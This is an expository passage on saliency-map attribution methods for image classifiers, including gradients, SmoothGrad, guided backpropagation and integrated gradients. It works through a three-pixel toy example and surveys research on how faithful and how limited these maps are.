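# Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP for image classifiers: what they measure, and the limits of explaining by pixels

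## Explaining a prediction by its pixels

In machine learning, a saliency map shows how much each part of an image mattered to one prediction by an image classifier. It is usually a heatmap over the original image, with strong colours on the pixels that mattered most. Vision scientists use the same term for a map of where people look. Saliency maps for deep neural networks go back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), and dozens of methods have followed, including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

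People want such maps because a classifier gives an answer without a reason. If a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", a radiologist would like to know whether the label came from the lungs or from a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its films and that happened to correlate with pneumonia in the training data. A feature like this marker, which predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, is called a shortcut. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting shortcuts among the reasons for drawing heatmaps, but warns that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network.

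### Numbers in, scores out

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A grey-scale photograph has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A CT scan has one number per voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. The shape of the grid doesn't matter for the mathematics, so Simonyan and colleagues write the numbers as one long list.

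A classifier is a function that turns that list into another list, with one number for each class. Simonyan and colleagues trained theirs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it outputs 1,000 numbers for each image, called class scores or logits. A last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations mostly start from the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score of "cat" has fallen. When Simonyan and colleagues generated a typical image of a class, using probabilities instead of scores produced worse pictures.

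If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, each pixel would have one weight, the same for every image, and we could see which pixels matter by reading the weights. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so there is no such weight to read. An attribution method produces a substitute. Given a model, an image and a class, it returns one number per input feature (a pixel, a patch or a larger region) as a measure of how much that feature mattered to that one score. This list of numbers is called an attribution, and it becomes a saliency map when it is arranged in the shape of the image and coloured. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual colours, red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower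 it. The maps of 2013 show only the strength of each feature's effect, without its sign.

Many of the methods rely on gradients. The gradient of a class score has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter.

An attribution concerns a single image, so it is much narrower than an explanation of the model. Simonyan and colleagues offered both kinds of explanation in the same paper. To explain a whole class, such as "dog", they started from a blank image and altered it step by step to raise the class score, with a penalty to keep the pixel values from becoming extreme. This produced an artificial picture of what the network treats as typically dog-like. Their saliency map instead starts from a given photograph and ranks its pixels. A map for one dog photograph is not, by itself, evidence of how the network handles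 other dogs.

Attribution is one of several ways to explain a single prediction. Others are to point to similar training images, find the smallest edit that would flip the label, or name a concept such as "stripes". In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) sort the approaches by the question each one addresses, which for saliency maps is "Where does the model look?" The phrase is handy but slightly misleading, because every pixel enters the calculation for every prediction and nothing in the network corresponds to looking at one part of the image. The map ranks the pixels by their influence on the result.

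### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Heatmaps from different methods look alike, but the sense in which a highlighted pixel "mattered" depends on the method. It can mean sensitivity (how the score reacts to a slight change in a pixel), contribution (how much a pixel added to the score compared with a reference image), or the effect of removal (how the score changes when a region is removed).

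Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from contribution with an example about money. A person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar would return almost ten times as much in the second investment, but the first produces $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite order, and both rankings are correct, even though the formula is linear and has only two terms.

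Gradient methods measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. They include the original saliency maps and later refinements such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient as marking the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. This is useful for fooling a classifier with a tiny edit, but less clearly useful for finding out where a score came from. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the output. This is called saturation, which means that the feature has already raised the score fully, so a small change in it no longer matters.

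A pixel's contribution is measured against a reference image, or baseline, which stands for "nothing there" and in practice is often plain black. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT measure contribution this way. Both are designed to make the attributions sum to the score of the image minus the score of the reference, a property called completeness. In the money example, the reference is investing nothing, and the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 add up to the whole $115,000.

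The attributions for a prediction can change with the choice of reference, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a score that is the product of two features, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the reference. They treat this as one case of a general rule that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

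Removal is the most tangible of the three. The simplest version, occlusion, covers part of the image with a grey patch, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. RISE and LIME hide many parts at a time, at random, and LIME then fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. These methods don't need access to the inside of the network, which is an advantage when a company sells only the outputs. But each altered copy, called a masked image, requires another run, and Ancona and colleagues mention methods that take hours for one picture. They also found that the size of the grey patch changes the map. In their example, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

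If a feature is removed by setting it to its reference value, the resulting change in the score equals the feature's contribution for a weighted sum, but not for a product of two features. Suppose both features are 1 and their reference values are 0. Setting either one to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so removal credits each feature with 1. These credits add up to 2, although the total to be explained is only 1.

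Ancona and colleagues found the same gap in a real network given a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but occluding one pixel at a time did not. To test which ranking was better, they deleted pixels in the order each method gave. Occlusion's ranking lowered the score more at first, but after about 20 deletions the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it more. Their explanation is that removing one pixel from the empty middle has little effect while its neighbours are in place, but removing several together has a larger effect. If so, the two maps measured different things and neither was wrong.

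SHAP and Grad-CAM don't fit neatly into this scheme. SHAP masks regions, as removal methods do, but it averages over many combinations of masks and divides the difference in score between the image and the reference among the regions, so its numbers are contributions. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the activations in a late layer of the network rather than the pixels. It weights that layer's grids of activations by their gradients, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This produces a coarse map of regions that doesn't divide the score exactly among pixels.

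Researchers use the same terms for different things, so readers need a heatmap's formula to know what it shows. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on text models, reserves "saliency" for contribution and calls the gradient "sensitivity", but the maps called "saliency maps" since 2013 are gradients. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", while many other researchers reserve "global" for explanations of a whole model.

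An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model does, whether or not it looks right to people. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a map can be crisp and convincing without being faithful, and that a faithful map can look wrong because the model has learned a shortcut.

### A classifier with three pixels

A toy classifier makes these differences easy to check by hand. Its images have three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and it has a single class score:

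f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃)

The image to explain is (1, 1, 0): two white pixels and a black one.

Pixels 1 and 2 are parts of the same bright stroke. The minimum caps their joint contribution to the score at 1, so once one is fully bright, the other adds nothing. Real images are full of such redundancy. For example, a network may need only one of a dog's two ears. Pixel 3 counts towards the class when it is dark, adding 0.5 when black and nothing when white, much as the empty middle of a handwritten zero helps to identify the digit.

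| Image | Pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The image to explain | (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 |
| All black | (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| All white | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

Black and white are both plausible ways to represent "nothing there", and neither scores zero. The image scores 1 higher than black and 0.5 higher than white, so the amount to be explained depends on which one is used.

Anyone who can see the formula can explain the score in a sentence by saying that at least one of the stroke's two pixels is bright and the third pixel is dark. An attribution gives only one number for each of the three pixels, which cannot easily express "at least one of the two". Ancona and colleagues also argue that, for networks in general, one number per feature is too little to describe how features interact.

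### Where the maps are in use

Medicine makes heavy use of attribution methods. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical image models, most often for X-ray and MRI. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies, and Grad-CAM alone in 20. Grad-CAM was also the most common family of methods in the 32 studies of CT, MRI and other volumetric scans that Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of explanation methods, 36 of them Grad-CAM. These reviews selected studies that explain a model's predictions, so they overstate how common explanation is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for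 MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues explained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that vision transformers now dominate computer vision. These networks cut the image into patches and relate every patch to the others. The researchers tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that a method's rank on convolutional networks does not reliably predict its rank on transformers.

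Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer, so their saliency maps must explain a text rather than a class. *DEX-AR* (2026) draws a heatmap for each word of the answer, then merges these into one for the sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks image patches and prompt words together for the models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods put no image patches among the ten most important inputs. Much of the list was answer letters, punctuation and words from the question. Word-by-word maps can also expose invented details. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that mentioned noodles when asked what was in some dishes. The heatmap for that word highlighted a part of the picture that contained nothing resembling noodles.

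## Gradients of the class score

The plain gradient map is the oldest saliency map for deep networks and the cheapest to compute. Simonyan and colleagues started from the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image, w is the list of pixel weights and b is a constant. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but very close to a given image I₀ its score is almost linear. The first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the score by its tangent at that image, supplies the weights:

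S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This w is the gradient. It describes the network only in a neighbourhood of I₀, which can be very small, and this causes many of the problems with gradient maps.

Backpropagation finds w in a single backward pass. To train a neural network, it works from the output back through the layers to find how each of the network's weights affects the error. For a saliency map, those weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value.

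Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that discarding the gradient's sign gave clearer maps for photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context in these images, so a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one.

Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects. They took the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients as a sample of the object's colours, let a segmentation algorithm extend the region to similar pixels, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation task this gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, the share of images for which none of five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it had trained on object locations, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had trained only on class labels. Their result is decent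 evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object, but weaker evidence that those pixels produced the classification.

In the three-pixel classifier, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), pixels can contribute to the score and still have a gradient of zero. At the image (1, 1, 0), the first two pixels add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either has no effect on the score. The gradient is (0, 0, −0.5). The map would show only the dark third pixel and omit the bright stroke formed by the first two, which supplies 1 of the 1.5 points in the score.

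This is called saturation. If we dim the stroke until the image is (0.3, 0.2, 0), the score falls from 1.5 to 1, but the gradient becomes (1, 1, −0.5) and the stroke becomes the brightest part of the map. The best-known way to address this is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image.

### Three rules for the backward pass

Most convolutional networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by each unit's slope, which is 1 if the unit's input was positive and 0 if it was negative. Two other methods change only this rule in the backward pass.

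Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a unit inside a network. It sends the unit's activation back towards the pixels through flipped copies of the network's filters. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small area (max pooling), DeconvNet returns the signal to that value's position. Simonyan and colleagues showed that each of these steps matches the gradient except the one at the ReLU, where DeconvNet passes the backward signal only if it is positive, regardless of what entered the unit on the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a layer's outputs are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. This rule is sensible for reconstructing a pattern, but it has little to do with how a pixel influences a score.

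Guided backpropagation applies both conditions at once. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max pooling. DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable pictures from the network's higher layers, but guided backpropagation produced sharp ones. It drops negative signals, which belong to units that would reduce the activation under study.

With x for the number that entered the ReLU and R for the signal that comes back to it, the rules are:

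| Method | Signal passed down | x = 2, R = 3 | x = 2, R = −3 | x = −1, R = 3 | x = −1, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. The toy classifier shows what this costs. With s = x₁ + x₂, there are at least two ways to build the term min(1, s) from ReLUs:

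- 1 − ReLU(1 − s)
- ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

The two versions give the same output for every image. At (1, 1, 0), s is 2. In the first version, the only ReLU is off, and all three rules give the stroke zero. In the second, both ReLUs are on, and the signals reaching them on the backward pass are 1 and −1. The plain gradient passes both signals, which cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and keeps the 1, so each stroke pixel gets a value of 1.

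So guided backpropagation shows the stroke in one network and hides it in another, although the two give the same output for every input. The stroke does matter, but the method shows it in the first network only because of how that network happens to be wired. Its maps of real networks also change little when researchers randomise the weights, which suggests that they depend little on what the network learned.

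### Gradient times input

Another variant multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The product is meant to measure how much the pixel contributed to the score, relative to an input of zero, rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. In a linear model, the gradient is the pixel's weight, so the product is exactly what the pixel added to the score.

In a ReLU network with no constant terms (biases), doubling every pixel value doubles the score, so the products of each pixel value and its gradient add up to the score. Ancona and colleagues proved that in such networks, with a reference of zero, gradient times input gives the same attributions as two more elaborate methods, DeepLIFT (in its "rescale" form) and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

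The toy classifier does have constants, and multiplying its gradient (0, 0, −0.5) by the image (1, 1, 0) gives a blank map, (0, 0, 0). The stroke disappears because its gradient is zero, and the third pixel does too because its value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, this method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier has correctly recognised the ball.

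The map also depends on an arbitrary choice of how pixel values encode brightness. Suppose the same picture is stored as a negative, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and the classifier's formula changes to match. The score is still 1.5, but the third pixel now has a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, so the map becomes (0, 0, 0.5).

Multiplying the gradient by the image usually gives a map that looks sharper than the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

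### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are grainy, with bright dots scattered over the object and the background. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the gradient maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 random images and found the maps consistently more coherent than plain or integrated gradients. They also chose the noise level by eye, because they knew of no good way to measure the quality of a map.

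SmoothGrad doesn't help with saturation unless the noise is large enough to push the input out of the flat region. In the toy example with σ = 0.1, the sum x₁ + x₂ averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The stroke's gradient is nonzero only if the sum falls below 1, which is about seven standard deviations away and has a probability of less than one in a trillion per copy. The averaged gradient is therefore still effectively (0, 0, −0.5). Even at σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range, the average gradient at each stroke pixel is only about 0.0002.

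The noise can also push pixels beyond black or white. All three pixels of the toy image are already fully black or white, so seven in eight noisy copies contain at least one impossible value. The toy formula works just as well on such values, but a real network was never trained on them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that out-of-range samples add noise to the map that was not in the original gradient, and proposes a sampling scheme that adapts to the valid range.

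### Why the maps look noisy

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the grain. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply that their value at any one point means little. To support the second explanation, they moved from one image to another that people can't tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied by amounts that were large compared with the largest derivative in the whole image.

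A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether these jumps cause the grain in gradient maps. They trained otherwise identical networks in which they replaced the ReLU with versions whose corner was rounded to different degrees. On all three data sets, the gradient maps had more fine-grained content the closer the corner was to the sharp corner of a standard ReLU.

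The grain therefore seems to be a property of the network rather than an error in the calculation, although *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as uncertain. This doesn't make the scattered pixels important in the ordinary sense. A ripple of the form a · sin(ωx) never changes the score by more than a, but its slope reaches a × ω. With a = 0.001 and ω = 10,000, the ripple is invisible in the score, but its slope reaches 10. The gradient would be correct but a poor guide to what happens when the pixel changes by a visible amount.

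Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) make this point in general in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in the score, and adding noise to the image suppresses them, so SmoothGrad keeps a middle band of variations whose position depends on σ. They prove that, for a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, two noise levels can give contradictory attributions for the same prediction. Adjusting the noise until the map looks right is therefore risky, because the person adjusting it may stop at the map they expected.

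SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and this average equals the gradient of the average score over those copies. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact sensitivity map of a blurred version of the network, not of the network that classifies the images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap" and argue that smoother maps from such stand-in models are less faithful to the original. For learning how the score reacts to moderate changes in the image, though, the blurred network may well be the better one to examine.

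### Smoother training

The alternative is to train a smoother network rather than change the explanation method. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the maps less noisy, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked better than either alone.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a reason to expect an effect from training. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), the gradient is H′(w · x) · w, and when the image moves from x to x′ the gradient changes by at most

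(largest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Low curvature and small weights thus keep the maps stable. The bound only motivates what follows, because it covers one layer and requires a smooth H. The slope of a ReLU jumps, so its curvature has no finite maximum.

They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which first changes each training image slightly to raise the network's error as much as possible. A third version added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet).

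Adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient maps on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but they changed more relative to the change in the network's output. On the measure of this relative change, where lower is better, ordinary training scored 2.33 on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training scored 2.55. Blurring lowered the latter score only to 2.54, and it did not bring the plain gradient back to the level of ordinary training on any of the three data sets.

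The price in accuracy was high:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from the first two data sets. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' agreement that the map made them trust the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The students, who didn't know which network had produced which map, were thus more inclined to trust the networks that make about twice as many mistakes. This suggests that a pleasing map reveals little about the quality of a classifier.

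A smoother network may be worth having for other reasons, such as being harder to fool. But its clean map doesn't explain the predictions of the more accurate network it replaced.

### Does the gradient concern the prediction at all?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic problem with gradients than saturation or noise. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no probability, even if that amount varies from image to image. For any function g of the image, a network with scores S + g makes the same predictions as one with scores S, but every gradient map changes by the gradient of g.

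We can see this in the toy classifier by adding a second class, with any score, and then adding 5x₁ to both scores. The probabilities don't change, but the gradient of the first class's score at (1, 1, 0) changes from (0, 0, −0.5) to (5, 0, −0.5). The first pixel, which had a value of zero in the saliency map, now dominates it.

Ordinary networks have no such function added to them, yet their gradients still have a recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that this structure arises because each class score also acts as a rough model of what images of the class look like. One can read the score as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant. Its gradient then shows how to change the image to make it more typical of the class, which is different from showing what separates that class from the others.

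They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implicit image model fitted the data better or worse. Networks with a better fit had clearer, less noisy gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and checked whether an ordinary network still classified the images correctly. Gradients from the better-fitted networks were more successful at picking out pixels unimportant to the ordinary network than its own gradients were. Gradient maps therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about the images themselves, and are probably not mainly a record of how one particular network decides.

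Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using gradients of class scores for explanation. The simplest fix is to use the gradient of the training loss or of the difference between two class scores, because a function added equally to every class score cancels in both. However, they show that a rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing its value. The loss gradient is also close to zero for very confident predictions. To explain why an image scores higher for one class than another, the difference between the two scores still seems a more defensible starting point than a single score.

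### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the usual reading of a gradient map, that large gradients mark the informative pixels. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new data sets, one that kept only the top k% of pixels and one that kept only the bottom k%. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the bottom-k% network's accuracy from the top-k% network's. If the usual reading is right, the difference should be positive. For a random ranking, it should be about zero.

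For ordinary residual networks (a common convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The gradients of a simpler network did better than chance on photographs of house numbers but not on Fashion-MNIST. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was always or almost always positive.

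This test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined the class. Each image has two halves, stacked in random order. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, but the networks' gradient maps highlighted both halves.

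When the digit was always on top, the gradients of newly trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, and named this feature leakage. They supported this conclusion with a theorem about a simplified data set, where the signal can occupy any of several positions. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, at least one classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has an equally large gradient at all of those positions, whether or not the signal is there.

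Leakage still appears in more recent experiments. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) treats it as a sign that networks rely on irrelevant features, and uses a smoother form of training to counter it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also finds it in maps from integrated gradients, and reduces it by correcting the network with a single cleaned image. But the predictions hardly changed when the pattern was gone, so "reliance" is a doubtful description. The network may only be sensitive to slight changes in the half where a digit might have been. The gradient measures that sensitivity correctly, but the sensitivity is not evidence that the pattern contributed to the answer.

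In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for why adversarial training helps. They distinguish changes that lead to another realistic image from changes that don't, such as random speckle. They proved that if a network is insensitive to small unrealistic changes, its gradient must point mostly along realistic ones. In their experiments, moderately robust training first made networks less sensitive to unrealistic changes, and their gradients came to resemble those of a generative image model. With more robustness, the networks also lost sensitivity to realistic changes, and both accuracy and the resemblance declined.

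Their account also implies that, whatever the training method, a gradient can single out the object only if the rest of the image carries no information about the class. In a data set that mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, the background helps to identify the class, so even an ideal classifier's gradient could spread over the whole image.

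## Contributions measured from a reference image

The gradient at an image measures only the effect of very small changes to that image, so it misses the bright stroke in the three-pixel classifier. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method starts from a reference image without the stroke, gradually changes it into the image being explained, and adds up the gradients along the way.

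With F for the class score, x for the image and x′ for the reference, the attribution of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes along a straight line from the reference to the photograph. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the total change in the pixel's value. With a black reference, the intermediate images are dimmer copies of the photograph.

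With black, (0, 0, 0), as the reference for the toy image (1, 1, 0), where F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(1 − x₃), the intermediate images are (α, α, 0). Until α reaches 0.5, the first two pixels add up to less than 1 and each has a gradient of 1. After that, both gradients are 0. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the path, and each of these pixels changes by 1, so each gets 0.5. The third pixel doesn't change, so it gets 0. The resulting map, (0.5, 0.5, 0), shows only the stroke, which was missing from the gradient map.

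For a real network, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Every step needs its own backward pass, so the map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

### Why the attributions add up

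Integrated gradients is complete, which means that its attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof is short. Let g(α) be the score of the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′). Then

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

The second step is the fundamental theorem of calculus and the third is the chain rule.

Users can use completeness to check whether they have taken enough steps. In the toy case with 25 steps, 12 of the 25 gradients fall below the cap, so each stroke pixel gets 12/25, or 0.48. The map then sums to 0.96 instead of 1, and more steps would reduce the error. But completeness provably holds for any reference, so a map can pass this check even if the reference was poorly chosen.

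The gradient must exist almost everywhere along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that this fails for the simple function max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on that line, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it. Software will still return a map, but it depends on how the program breaks ties.

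A bigger practical worry is where on the path the credit comes from. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the score of an ImageNet classifier, Inception V4, along the path. The score rose at small values of α and then quickly flattened. With a black reference, most of the credit therefore comes from very dark versions of the photograph, which look little like anything in the training data. The contributions still add up to the correct total, but much of that total reflects how the network behaves on images it was never meant to classify.

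### Two axioms and a uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the images. They put two axioms first.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defines an axiom called sensitivity. If the image and the reference differ in a single feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The name is confusing because the gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes, violates the axiom. The paper's counterexample is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with 0 as the reference and 2 as the input. The score rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat for x above 1, so the gradient at the input is 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the distance between reference and input, 2, by the average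 gradient along the path, 0.5, and attributes the full change of 1 to the feature.

The other axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers are arranged differently. Gradients satisfy it because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. Integrated gradients also satisfies it because it is calculated from gradients. Guided backpropagation doesn't satisfy it, as the two ways of building the toy classifier's stroke showed.

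Many other methods satisfy both axioms, because there are many paths from a reference to an image. In the toy classifier, we could brighten the first pixel fully before brightening the second. The first would then raise the score by 1 and the second by 0, giving the attribution (1, 0, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). Both attributions are complete, but each gives two interchangeable pixels different credit.

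*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore makes a claim of uniqueness in two parts. The first is that path methods, which integrate gradients along some route, are the only ones that satisfy four conditions:

- implementation invariance
- completeness
- linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions)
- a zero attribution for any feature on which the score does not depend at all

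The second is that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

The first part relies on a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem doesn't carry over. Friedman assumed that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that it never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. But a class score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, the claim is false. A path on which a pixel overshoots its final value and then returns satisfies all four conditions, but it can give negative credit even when brightening any pixel only raises the score, which no average of direct paths can do.

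Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving pixels from the reference towards the image never lowers the score, then no pixel may get a negative attribution. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths on which each pixel moves only towards its value in the image. These methods include Shapley values, which split the credit for min(x₁, x₂) equally between the two inputs, whereas integrated gradients gives it all to the smaller one.

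The second part also needed correcting, because other single paths treat interchangeable features alike too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out the straight line by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is measured in other units and the model, image and reference are converted to match. They also prove characterisations that don't assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's share to be proportional to its value when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero.

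These later results are a sound argument for the straight line if one accepts the axioms. Linearity and completeness seem harmless, but they are also premises of a later theorem about how little such attributions may reveal. The axioms also help to choose only the path between the reference and the input image, not the reference itself.

### Relevance and differences sent backwards

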